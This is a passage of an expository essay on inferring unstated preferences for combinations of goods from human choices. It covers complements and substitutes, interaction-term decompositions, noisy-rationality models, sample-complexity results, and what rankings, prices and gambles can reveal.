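# Learning Unstated Preferences for Combinations from Human Behaviour

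## What it means to want things only in combination

People want many things only in combination with others. A left shoe is useful with a right shoe, a lock with its key, and a jigsaw with all its pieces. Economists study such preferences to explain what people buy, and auction designers study them so that bidders can ask for sets of goods. AI researchers encounter them whenever they build a system that has to infer what people want from what they do. People rarely mention these preferences, and the simplest way of learning from behaviour, which is to value each item separately and add up the values, gets them wrong.

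Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 to a customer and a single shoe is worth 0. A program has to fit a value to each shoe using the records of a shop that sells shoes only in pairs. Values of 5 for a left shoe and 5 for a right shoe fit the records perfectly, since one pair comes to 10 and two pairs to 20. Values of 3 and 7 would fit just as well. But if the program uses the values of 5 to work out what four left shoes are worth, it adds them up and returns 20, when the true answer is 0. More records from the same shop would not help, because they would all be about pairs.

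### Bundles and utility functions

The standard solution is to assign values to bundles. A bundle is a set of items, with quantities where they matter, that a person values as a whole. A utility function gives each bundle a number, which is higher for bundles the person prefers. Economists usually write a bundle as a list of quantities, so (2, 1) might stand for two left shoes and one right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this hides an ambiguity, because people care about what they can do with the goods. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Similarly, people want a left shoe so that they can walk, which also requires a right shoe.

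A utility function is additive if a bundle's value is the sum of its items' separate values. For L left shoes and R right shoes it is a weighted sum:

u(L, R) = a·L + b·R

The program in the shoe shop used this formula with a = b = 5.

Items are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, define the term with a pair of shoes, and they add a case from the sale of radio spectrum: a mobile phone operator may value licences in two adjacent cities above the sum of the two, since its customers like to roam between them. Perfect complements are worth nothing apart, and for them the formula is

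u(L, R) = 10·min(L, R)

where min picks the smaller of the two quantities. One pair gives 10, four left shoes give 0, and two left shoes with three right ones give 20, because the third right shoe adds nothing.

Most complements are less extreme than shoes. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, imagine a diner who would pay $40 for a fine steak with a bottle of Château Lafite but only $10 for either alone, so the combination adds $20. They also give the opposite case, a buyer who would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one and still only $10 for both. The shirts are substitutes because they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, since either can serve in place of the other. A simple formula for substitutes is u = min(K, number of items), in which each item is worth 1 until the buyer has K of them, and further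 items add nothing.

"Substitutes" has a second, confusing meaning. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, follows microeconomics textbooks and uses the word for goods whose utility is a weighted sum, such as two brands of cherry soda, where one more can of either always adds the same amount. In auction terms that utility is additive, and the two brands are substitutes only if the second can is worth less once you have the first.

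The last shape is the threshold preference, in which items have value only once enough of them are present:

u = 1 if at least k of the n items are present, else 0

Nisan, in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, describes a bidder who puts a value of 1 on any set containing at least half of the items for sale and 0 on anything smaller. Someone buying shares to control a company is in roughly that position. More generally, a bidder might need at least k of the n items. If k is n, the items are perfect complements, like the links of a communication path, which is useless with one link missing. If k is 1, they are pure substitutes. For values of k in between, the first k − 1 items add nothing, the next adds the full value of 1, and any further items add nothing.

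Lehmann and colleagues show that a utility function with no complements can acquire some once the person owns something. They define the marginal value of a set A, for someone who already has W, as the value of A and W together minus the value of W alone. For example, suppose a household has a torch that runs on one battery and a radio that needs two, each worth 2 when it works. One battery is worth 2, two are still worth 2 because they can power the torch or the radio but not both, and three are worth 4. No two sets of batteries are worth more together than apart. Once the household owns one battery, however, a second adds nothing, while a second and a third together add 2. Those two batteries are now perfect complements, and an observer who does not know what the household already owns will misread the purchase.

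Saying that a combination is "worth more than the sum" of its parts makes sense only if values can be meaningfully added, and many economists treat utility as only a ranking. Lehmann and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring value in money. Without such a unit, some preferences for combinations disappear when the scale changes. Bergen and colleagues use the Cobb–Douglas function, u = A^α·B^(1−α), for a holiday with A days on the beach and B days on a cruise, where a mixture is best but an extra day of either still helps. The logarithm of this function ranks all such holidays in the same order, but it is a plain sum, α·log A + (1−α)·log B. No change of scale can turn the value of a pair of shoes into a sum in this way. If a left shoe alone ranks no higher than nothing, and neither does a right shoe, an additive function has to give each of them zero, and therefore also give zero to the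 pair, which should rank higher.

### Why people do not say so

The auction literature mostly assumes that bidders know what every package is worth to them and could report those values if asked. Outside auctions, many preferences are unarticulated, meaning that the person has not stated them, whether or not she could.

Sometimes a preference for a combination goes unstated because nobody has asked about it. A customer may be able to explain that she wants a lamp only if the matching shade is in stock, but the order form has one box per item. Asking her about the lamp and the shade together would settle the matter.

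In other cases the preference seems too obvious to mention. Nobody tells an assistant to buy shoes in pairs, because any human assistant would know. A program may be able to learn such preferences from other people's behaviour. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on learning human values from observed behaviour, makes the general point that people share many of their values, so data from others can make up for having few observations of any one person. That should work well for shoes but badly for a private habit, such as wanting a particular mug only with a particular tea.

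The hardest case is the person who cannot put the preference into words. She may put together jackets and trousers that go well without being able to give the rule, and if asked directly she will give a poor answer or invent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty, in which someone choosing among five objects knows that she likes the first best, so she has no need to rank the other four and may never have done so. If she thought about it, she could settle some of these missing rankings in only one way, so there is a fact for an observer to discover. She could settle others in several ways, and then it is doubtful that the preference exists before something forces her to form it.

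### From behaviour to preference

Economists have long used choices to infer preferences that people haven't stated, an idea called revealed preference. If a customer takes one bundle when she could have had another for the same money, her choice is evidence that she likes the first at least as well. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to anything in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists now instead understand a preference as a mental ranking for which choices are evidence. On that view, an inference from choice to preference can be mistaken. In a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans stresses that choices depend on beliefs and plans as well as preferences. A customer who leaves a shop with one shoe may want both shoes and believe that the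 other is in the box.

In AI, the corresponding field is reward learning, which infers a numerical objective, the "reward", from a person's behaviour, comparisons or other feedback. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the system learns how to act to collect it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observed sequences of a person's actions and an assumption about how she chooses, then looks for a reward that would explain those actions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems, and its entry into AI to Ng and Russell in 2000. The problem generally has no unique solution because many rewards can produce the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

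Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, considerably widen the range of usable behaviour by treating every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person was never shown those options. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen not to leave it running. A robot can also learn from the state of a hallway. If it finds shoes lined up at the entrance, it can infer that somebody cared enough to put them there, because shoes don't end up in a row without effort.

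As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, an observer has to guess the options when nobody lists them, and a wrong guess spoils the inference. In the shoe shop, a customer who buys a pair when single shoes are on the next shelf at half the price reveals something about whether they want single shoes, but the same purchase reveals nothing about that if the shop sells only pairs.

### Noisy rationality

To turn choices into numbers a learner also needs an assumption about how reliably people pick what they prefer. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

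P(choice) ∝ exp(β·utility)

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times β, which measures how consistent the person is. Suppose a customer chooses between a pair of shoes, worth 10, and a single shoe, worth 0. At β = 0 she picks at random and takes the pair half the time. At β = 0.1 she takes it 73% of the time, and at β = 0.5 more than 99%. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 100%. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, and assuming as little else about the person as possible. A wider margin means a lower β.

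*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the default model of imperfect choice in reinforcement learning. The model also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chat assistants on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

The formula can be used to compare two candidate utility functions for the shoe problem, the additive one with 5 per shoe and the pairwise one, 10·min(L, R). The program starts with even odds between them, and the customer chooses between a pair and two left shoes. The additive function gives 10 for both options, so it predicts that she is equally likely to choose either, while the pairwise function gives 10 for the pair and 0 for the two left shoes. If β is 0.5 and she takes the pair, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of the pairwise function, and five such choices raise them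 to about 31 to 1. For a more careless customer, with β at 0.1, the same five choices raise them to only about 7 to 1. Choices between a pair and nothing never change the odds, because both functions give 10 for the pair and 0 for nothing.

If the customer absent-mindedly picks the two left shoes once, that slip shifts the odds towards the additive function by a factor of about 75 with β set to 0.5, but by a factor of less than 2 with β set to 0.1. This is consistent with *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which finds, by experiment and by theory, that setting β too high is especially harmful to what a learner infers. Standard practice is still to use one value for all the data, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one judgement to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

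### Four separate questions

The question of whether an AI system can learn combination preferences from behaviour consists of four others, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

The calculation above succeeded because the candidate functions included one that could express the preference, the pairwise function. A weighted sum cannot represent a customer who prefers a pair of shoes both to two left shoes and to two right shoes. The first preference would require her to value a right shoe above a left one, and the second would require the reverse. Bergen and colleagues similarly point out that it mostly makes no sense to ask whether someone prefers a bicycle's frame or its wheels. A model could express any preference among bundles by storing a separate number for each one, but Cramton and colleagues point out that m items form 2^m bundles. Twenty items already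 form more than a million.

If a shop sells items only in pairs, even a learner with a rich model can't tell from purchases there whether people want the items only in combination. The learner needs to see someone make a choice where the candidate utility functions predict different choices, and it needs to know what the options were.

Five well-chosen observations were nearly enough to decide between two candidates for one kind of item. A real learner will probably need more data, because it faces far more candidates and few of the choices it observes will be as informative as one between a matching pair of shoes and two left shoes.

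If the model cannot express the preference, the learner will still return an answer, which may look reasonable. *Data for IRL* has a small constructed example in which an agent must fetch a key from one corner of a grid before it can open a chest in another. When the data do not record whether the agent is carrying the key, a standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, places reward along the agent's path and misses the connection between the key and the chest. A variant of the method copes much better with this grid but does not solve the general problem of missing information.

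## How rich a model must be, and how much data it needs

An additive model of the shoe shop has only one number per shoe, and the obvious repair is to add a third number for the pair. Let x_L be 1 if a bundle contains a left shoe and 0 if it doesn't, and let x_R do the same for a right shoe. Then

u = 0·x_L + 0·x_R + 10·x_L·x_R

is correct for both single shoes and for the pair. The 10 is an interaction term, the part of a bundle's value that belongs to a group of items jointly and to no smaller group within it. The diner's steak and wine have an interaction term of +20, and the two $10 shirts have one of −10. For two items, then, a positive term means complements and a negative term means substitutes.

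A model may also need terms for groups of three or more items. To someone with no other equipment, a camera body, a lens and a battery are worth nothing individually or in pairs. A model with terms only for single items and pairs would have to set all six terms to zero, so it would value the complete camera at zero too.

### Interaction terms

Any utility function on bundles is a sum of interaction terms, and there is exactly one way to write it as such a sum. Count the empty bundle as worth 0. The term for a single item is then its value alone. The term for a pair is the pair's value minus the two single terms, and the term for a triple is the triple's value minus the three single terms and the three pair terms inside it. In general, if m(T) is the term for a group T,

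m(S) = u(S) − Σ m(T), summed over every smaller non-empty group T inside S

Rearranging this equation shows that u(S) is the sum of all the terms inside S. Each term is unique because the values of the smaller bundles already determine everything on the right-hand side.

The decomposition saves no space by itself, since it has as many terms as there are non-empty bundles. It saves space only if we assume that groups of more than k items have no terms. For 100 items, k = 1 gives the additive model, with 100 single terms. Pairs add 4,950 terms, triples add 161,700, and groups of four add almost 4 million. A model with no limit has about 1.3 × 10^30 terms. The counts grow in the same way when the items are events, such as fetching a key and reaching a chest.

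Pair terms alone can be too few even for goods that people want in pairs, such as shoes. Suppose a matching pair is worth 10 and the shop has two identical pairs, so that either left shoe goes with either right shoe. Each of the four left–right combinations gets a term of +10. Two left shoes and one right shoe contain two of those combinations but are worth only 10, so every group of three needs a term of −10. All four shoes are worth 20, but their pair and triple terms cancel out (40 − 40), so the full set needs a term of +20. A model that stopped at pair terms would value the two pairs at 40. The extra terms are needed because one left shoe can replace the other, which makes the shoes substitutes as well as complements.

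### One preference, several descriptions

Threshold preferences are much worse in this respect. Suppose a committee has five members, and a meeting is worth 1 to its chair if at least three of them come and 0 otherwise. Single members and pairs have terms of 0, and each of the ten trios has a term of +1. A group of four contains four trios but is worth only 1, so each of the five groups of four needs a term of −3. The full committee contains ten trios and five groups of four, whose terms add up to 10 − 15 = −5, so it needs a term of +6. The short rule "any 3 of 5" therefore needs sixteen non-zero terms, including one for the full committee. A model that stopped at trios would value a fully attended meeting at 10 instead of 1.

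The rule is short in English because English has a phrase for it. Other ways of writing down preferences have their own short forms, including a list of valued bundles, where any bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. The chair's preference takes ten entries in such a list, one for each trio. Auctions use these lists, and an auctioneer can build one by questioning the bidder. The table compares the two descriptions for four preferences.

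| Preference | Non-zero interaction terms | Entries in a list of bundles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items worth 1 each, added up | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Any 1 of 20 items is enough | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Any 10 of 20 | 616,666 | 184,756 |

When the values of 20 items add up, every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle it contains, so every bundle needs its own entry in the list. When any one of the 20 is enough, the list needs only 20 entries, but all of the million or so groups have a nonzero interaction term, which alternates between +1 and −1 with group size. Both descriptions are impractically long for "any 10 of 20", although a program can express it in one line by storing the group and the number required.

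The number of terms a function needs also depends on the convention for when a term counts. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) uses a decomposition by Vainsencher, Dekel and Mannor in which a group's term counts if the bundle contains any member of the group, rather than only if it contains them all. "Any 1 of 20" then takes one term, a +1 for the whole group. A pair of shoes takes three terms, which are +10 for the left shoe, +10 for the right and −10 for the group of both, which counts if either shoe is present. The convention doesn't change what a limit on group size means, because a function with no terms above size k under one convention has none above size k under the other.

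Several researchers have used this freedom. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) gives algorithms for learning functions that have few non-zero terms under one of several decompositions, and connects these decompositions to complements and substitutes. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes a result about submodular functions, in which an extra item never adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. If such a function takes only whole-number values from 0 to k, it can be described exactly by a set of clauses that each mention at most 2k items. "Any 1 of 20" is such a function with k = 1, so it needs clauses of at most two items each, even though it has a million interaction terms.

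So whether a model is rich enough depends on the language it uses. A model with interactions up to size three can't express the chair's preference, and a model that stores one rule of the form "any k of this group" can't express a steak worth $10 alone and $40 with the wine.

### Middle ground from decision analysis

Decision analysts help people weigh up options with many attributes, such as possible sites for an airport, and they needed something between the additive model and a separate number for every combination long before machine learning did. One answer is the multiplicative utility function in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For items that are either present or absent, it takes the form

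1 + c·u(S) = the product of (1 + c·w_i) over all items i in S

where w_i is the value of item i alone and c is a single constant for the whole function. A positive c makes the items complements and a negative c makes them substitutes, and as c approaches 0 the function becomes additive. For the diner, w is 10 for both the steak and the wine and c is 0.2. The right-hand side is 3 × 3 = 9, so the two together are worth $40, as they should be. A hundred items need only 101 numbers.

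Using a single c for all combinations limits what the model can represent. If the diner would also pay $10 for a dessert alone, the same c makes all three items worth $130, and the model has no other parameter to correct that value. One function also can't represent both complementary shoes and substitutable shirts, because c has only one sign. Nor can it represent perfect complements. If each shoe alone has w = 0, every factor is 1 and the pair is worth nothing.

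A further problem is that a learner gains nothing by moving from an additive to a multiplicative model if it knows only which of two guaranteed bundles someone prefers. As long as all the factors are positive, the multiplicative function ranks bundles just as some additive function does, for the same reason as the Cobb–Douglas function. The complementarity does show up in money values, or in choices between gambles, which were Keeney and Raiffa's main concern.

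A more flexible approach is to choose which items may interact. Bacchus and Grove's *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) takes the idea from Bayesian networks, which keep probability calculations manageable by treating some variables as independent once others are known. The counterpart for utility is conditional additive independence. Take a phone, a case and a charger. The case and the charger are each useful only with the phone, but neither makes the other more useful, so

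u(phone, case, charger) = f(phone, case) + g(phone, charger)

Bacchus and Grove show that the independence condition holds if and only if the utility function splits into a sum of this kind. Generalised additive independence extends the idea to any collection of groups, which may overlap as they do here. Each group's function can take any form, so the model can represent perfect complements and thresholds as long as all the items involved are in the same group. In the decomposition, the designer allows interaction terms inside the chosen groups and sets all the others to zero.

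If 100 items fall into 50 natural pairs, the model needs 150 terms instead of the 5,050 in a full set of single and pair terms. This reduction depends on knowing which items belong together, and there are about 3 × 10^78 ways to pair off 100 items. An analyst can learn the pairs by interviewing the client, but a program that only observes behaviour has to infer both the pairs and the values.

### What it costs in data

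If people could put an exact price on any bundle, learning interactions up to size k would be straightforward. The program would ask for the value of every bundle of k or fewer items, then calculate each bundle's interaction term by subtracting the terms for all the smaller bundles it contains. With 100 items, learning pair terms would take 5,050 questions, or about 14 hours at ten seconds each. Adding triples would bring the total to 166,750 questions and more than 19 days. For n items and a fixed k, the number of questions grows roughly as n^k. If k grows with n, the number eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

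People are bad at this kind of pricing, so Balcan and colleagues ask what a program could learn if a person only said which of two bundles she liked better. Their algorithm starts from a random sample of bundles and sets some aside as landmarks, which it sorts from worst to best using the person's comparisons. Roughly a hundred landmarks are enough for 95% confidence that the program will be wrong no more than about 10% of the time. The algorithm then finds where each remaining bundle falls among the landmarks, which takes about seven comparisons per bundle. For each gap between neighbouring landmarks, it searches for weights on the interaction terms, with a cut-off, that separate the bundles below the gap from those above it. To compare two new bundles, it searches for a cut-off that separates them.

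A model of n items with interactions up to size k has about n^k weights, and the number of examples needed to learn a cut-off rule grows in proportion to its number of weights. Balcan and colleagues state a sample size of about n^k/ε³ bundles in their main text, where ε is the share of mistakes allowed, but their proof shows that about n^k/ε² is enough. For 100 items, pair terms and ε = 0.1, that is 10 million and 1 million bundles respectively, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Triples need a hundred times as many. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and a particular person's tastes may be learnable from far fewer bundles.

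The theorem guarantees only that, with high probability over the sample, the program will correctly predict which of two bundles the person prefers for all but a fraction ε of random pairs of bundles drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If nearly all the bundles in that distribution consist of matched shoes, a program could meet the guarantee and still be wrong about four left shoes every time. The theorem also assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so the program would need extra data to handle the slips that noisy rationality allows for. The theorem does cover complements. In one of the paper's examples, a stamp collector values stamps from the same series more highly together, and k only has to be as large as the biggest series she is collecting.

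When most interactions are zero, fewer bundles can be enough. Balcan and colleagues use another decomposition and consider functions with few non-zero terms, where the learner doesn't know in advance which terms those are. The number of bundles needed then grows with the number of non-zero terms, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. By this scaling, for the 100 items in 50 pairs, a learner that considers every group of up to three items needs about a sixtieth of the data required to fit all 166,750 terms. However, the method's running time grows as the number of candidates raised to a power proportional to the number of non-zero terms, which is about 150 here, so no computer could carry it out. Their alternative runs in reasonable time but needs the full amount of data.

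Learning from purchases can take a lot of data even when there are no interactions between goods to learn. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, study a shopper with an additive utility function over n divisible goods, who buys the best bundle she can afford as prices and her budget change. Their algorithm compares the goods two at a time, using each purchase to narrow the range for the ratio of their values. It needs on the order of n²·ln(n²/δ)/δ observations to predict her purchases with an error rate of δ. With 100 goods and δ = 0.1, that is over a million shopping trips, again ignoring constant factors. They show only that any algorithm needs at least a number of observations proportional to n, so a better algorithm might need far fewer.

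Ruling out complements, such as a left and a right shoe, is not enough to make preferences easy to learn. *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) shows this for a hierarchy of function classes that all exclude complements. One of these classes describes a traveller who adds up the value of the amenities at each destination and picks the destination with the highest total. The learner sees random bundles along with their exact values. For the broadest classes, a reasonable amount of data lets the learner estimate the value of most bundles to within a factor of about √n, where n is the number of items, and no method can do much better in general. With 100 items that factor is 10, so a bundle that the learner values at $10 could be worth $100. Many of the paper's positive results still hold when the learner only quotes a price for each bundle and sees whether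 the person buys, which is closer to observing behaviour.

*Learning Set Functions with Limited Complementarity* (Zhang, 2019) allows complements but limits their degree. The measure of degree comes from *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (Chen, Teng and Zhang, 2018). It is roughly the number of items that must be present together before another item adds its full extra value. Zhang's example is a pen, which is useful only with paper. Only the paper has to be there first, so the degree d is 1, as it is for a pair of shoes. "Any 3 of 5" has degree 2, because two members must be present before a third makes the meeting worthwhile, and "any 1 of 20" has degree 0. The chair's preference is therefore only one degree higher than a pair of shoes, although its interaction terms go up to size five.

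Zhang finds that the hard part is learning which bundles are worthless. For a function of degree d, a bundle is worth nothing exactly when every group of d + 1 or fewer items inside it is worth nothing. The learner can keep a list of these small worthless groups. For each worthless bundle in the sample, it adds all the small groups inside that bundle to the list, and it predicts that a new bundle is worthless if all of that bundle's small groups are listed. Zhang proves that a sample of 10(d + 1)·n^(d+1)·log(n/δ)/ε bundles is enough. With 100 items (n = 100), a 10% error rate (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 15 million bundles for d = 1 and 2.3 billion for d = 2. For bundles known to be worth something, the number of samples needed to estimate their value to within a moderate factor grows only as n², because the positive values cluster around the middle and an average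 is accurate enough.

Those results require that the learner sees bundle values and that each item appears in a bundle independently of the others. Zhang suggests a pawn shop as a realistic case, since different people bring in the items. Items in the shoe shop are about as far from independent as possible.

The factor of n^(d+1) is close to unavoidable. Zhang shows this by imagining a person for whom a separate coin toss decides whether each group of exactly d + 1 items is worth 0 or 1. Smaller groups are worth 0, and larger bundles are worth 1 if they contain a group worth 1. Knowing one group's value therefore doesn't help predict another's, and each observed bundle contains only a few of these groups, so any learner has to see many bundles.

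With no limit on the degree, the communication required can grow exponentially with the number of items. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) considers dividing L items between two agents to maximise total value. It proves that any procedure guaranteed to find the best division must in effect reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion prices at L = 30. This holds even if the agents are honest, because the obstacle is the amount of information. Exponential communication is still necessary if the agents have submodular preferences, or if they would settle for a guarantee of doing better than giving everything to whoever values the whole lot most.

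This result is about dividing goods between people, so it doesn't imply that learning one person's tastes well enough to be useful takes a billion observations. An assistant can get the shopping mostly right without solving Nisan and Segal's problem. But their conclusion carries over quite well. The only hope they see is to know in advance that preferences belong to some restricted class. In the most favourable class they discuss, a strong form of substitutes, one price per item is enough.

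### Does a large neural network remove the problem?

A large neural network can represent interactions of every size without anyone listing them. Each basic unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. A single unit can represent the chair's rule if it gives each committee member a weight of 1 and its curve has a sharp step between 2 and 3. With enough units, a network can match any utility function on a finite set of bundles, in the worst case by devoting a unit to each bundle.

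A network that can represent the right function may still not learn it. A network can represent both the additive and the pairwise function that fit the shoe shop's records. Which of the two the trained network resembles when someone asks about four left shoes depends on its design, its training method and any other data its developers used.

A larger network doesn't get around the lower bounds either, because they limit what any method can learn from a given amount of data. Zadimoghaddam and Roth report an extreme case that Beigman and Vohra proved for a shopper facing changing prices and budgets. If her utility function could be any function that increases with each good, no finite number of observed purchases gives a learner a useful guarantee about her next one that holds for every distribution of prices and budgets. Explaining her past purchases is much easier than predicting the next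 one, because a learner can always find a utility function that fits them if some increasing function does.

I think these are worst cases. People's tastes follow patterns, such as shoes going with shoes, rather than a separate coin toss for every trio of items. A learner that expects such patterns might need only a tiny fraction of the data. That reduction would come from the learner's expectations and have little to do with the size of the network.

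A small calculation shows how much those expectations can reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a learner is certain that a person's preference over 100 items has the form "any k of some group of five". There are about 376 million such rules. By a standard result in learning theory, about 230 random bundles, each labelled valuable or worthless, are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that any rule fitting them all is at least 90% accurate on bundles drawn the same way. A learner that instead allowed every interaction up to size five would have more than 79 million terms to estimate. But the learner restricted to these rules could not represent the steak-and-wine preference, however many dinners it observed.

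*Learning Neural Set Functions Under the Optimal Subset Oracle* (2022) trains a neural network on records of which subset someone chose as best, because the true utilities are hard to obtain in product recommendation. It fits the network by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reports good results on real data.

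## What choices can and cannot reveal about combinations

Even with a model that can represent any preference, a learner may be unable to tell how two items, A and B, interact from a complete record of one customer's choices among the bundles they can form. For example, she might choose A over nothing, B over A, and both items over B alone. Utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 10 for nothing, A, B and both fit her choices, but so do 0, 1, 2 and 3, or 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. The interaction terms are +7, 0 and −0.5, which would make A and B complements, independent (worth exactly the sum of their separate values) or substitutes, respectively. Watching her make the same choices again can't distinguish the three utility functions, because they all rank the four bundles in the same order.

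For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. An assistant that can bring her any one of the four bundles for free should bring both items, whichever function is right. But if the utilities are in dollars and a shop sells A and B only as a $5 set, she should buy the set only if the first function is right.

### What a ranking leaves open

Economists have long expressed complementarity as supermodularity. A utility function is supermodular if, for any two bundles S and T,

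u(S ∪ T) + u(S ∩ T) ≥ u(S) + u(T)

where S ∪ T contains everything in either bundle and S ∩ T contains only what they share. Put another way, an item never adds less to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it, which reverses the submodular condition. For A and B the inequality is u(both) + u(nothing) ≥ u(A) + u(B), which allows complements and independent items but rules out substitutes.

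Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, prove that supermodularity hardly restricts how a person ranks bundles. If there are finitely many bundles and she always strictly prefers having more, some supermodular utility function fits her ranking.

If a person strictly prefers any bundle to the smaller bundles it contains, a learner can explain her ranking by treating everything as complements or everything as substitutes. Suppose the learner gives the bundles, from worst to best, the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with equal values for ties. When neither of two bundles contains the other, she strictly prefers the combined bundle to both, so its value is at least double that of the better one and therefore at least the sum of the two. This makes the value function supermodular, which treats everything as complements. By the same reasoning, values that bunch up towards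 the top, such as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16, make the function submodular, which treats everything as substitutes.

The exceptions involve ties. Suppose a household needs only one corkscrew, so that corkscrew A, corkscrew B and both together are equally good, and all are better than none. Any utility function that fits these preferences gives the three bundles the same value, so u(A) + u(B) exceeds u(both) + u(nothing) and supermodularity fails. With a left and a right shoe, each alone ties with nothing and the pair is better, so no submodular function fits. Two brands of cherry soda, which textbooks call perfect substitutes, are not an exception, because their values add up and therefore satisfy the supermodular inequality with equality.

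If someone never minds having more, a supermodular function fits their ranking of bundles unless some addition improves a small bundle but not a larger one that contains it. Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, therefore describe supermodularity as a weak property. The exception requires an exact tie between the larger bundle with and without the addition. If a second corkscrew is worth even a cent as a spare, the tie disappears and the ranking again fits both supermodular and submodular functions.

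Rankings reveal more when there are more items to compare. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, but prefers tea with lemon to coffee with lemon. No additive function can produce this reversal. Subtracting the values of the single items shows that lemon and tea must have a larger interaction term than lemon and coffee in every function that fits. The ranking still leaves open whether lemon and tea are complements or just weaker substitutes than lemon and coffee. An assistant could learn which drink to serve with lemon without learning the sign of either interaction term.

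Shopping records don't remove the ambiguity. Chambers and Echenique show that if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases at various prices, a supermodular one does too, as long as the shopper never buys less than she could have afforded. The record can become informative if the function is also assumed to be concave, meaning that extra amounts of the goods add less and less. In one of their examples, a shopper has $4.20 to spend, with A at $2 and B at $1.10, and buys one A and two B. Later she has $5.20, with A at $2.10 and B at $1, and buys two A and one B. She has more money and B has become cheaper, yet she buys less of it. A supermodular function can explain both purchases, and so can a concave one, but no function with both properties can, because together they imply that extra money never leads her to buy less of anything.

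### Choices that break the tie

A learner can infer more if the options include something that supplies a scale, such as money. It can ask the customer what she would pay for B when she has nothing, and again when she already has A. If utility is in dollars, her answers will be $2 and $9 under the first of the three functions, $2 and $2 under the second, and $2 and $1.50 under the third.

This works if a customer's utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that it equals the value of her goods plus the money she has left. Otherwise, the two prices may differ for reasons unrelated to combinations. A customer who has just spent most of her cash on a camera may offer very little for a lens, even though the camera makes her want the lens much more.

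Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, found a similar ambiguity in the training of language models. A record of which answer people preferred counts correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake as one win each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such records can always select the model that its developer would most prefer. To address this, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two answers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than picking the better answer.

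A model trained on these prices predicted further prices with a squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on wins alone. So the prices contain information that the wins lack, although the prices were hypothetical. The annotators also priced only one improvement at a time. To learn whether two improvements are worth more together, a researcher would have to ask annotators to price one of them twice, with and without the other.

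Chance can provide a scale too. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, consider a choice between two gambles at even odds. One gives a person both good things or neither, and the other gives her one or the other. If she maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, she prefers "both or neither" exactly when

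u(both) + u(nothing) > u(A) + u(B)

Each item has the same chance of turning up in either gamble, so only the interaction term can make a difference.

The paper's example is wealth and health. Someone might value money less when she is too ill to enjoy it, which makes the two complements, or more because it can pay for care, which makes them substitutes. Eeckhoudt and colleagues mention that Viscusi and Evans found wealth and health to be complements in data on workplace injuries, but mostly substitutes when they looked only at minor injuries. The sign of an interaction can thus depend on how much of each thing is at stake.

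The test also extends to larger groups. Suppose a photographer chooses between two gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. The first gives her a camera body, a lens and a battery together, or just one of the three. The second gives her nothing, or two of the three. Each item has the same probability in both gambles, as does each pair, so her preference between the gambles depends only on the interaction term for the full set.

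But choices between gambles also depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose the diner who would pay $10 for a steak, $10 for the wine and $40 for both has a utility equal to the square root of the dollar value. "Both or neither" gives her an average utility of √40/2 and "one or the other" gives her √10, both about 3.16. She is indifferent, so the test classifies steak and wine as independent even though the combination adds $20. A learner could correct for this by first observing her choices between gambles for money, but only if it could detect that the correction was needed.

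Noisy rationality offers another way out. If her choices follow it and she repeatedly picks one of the four bundles, then

P(both)·P(nothing) / (P(A)·P(B)) = exp(β·interaction term)

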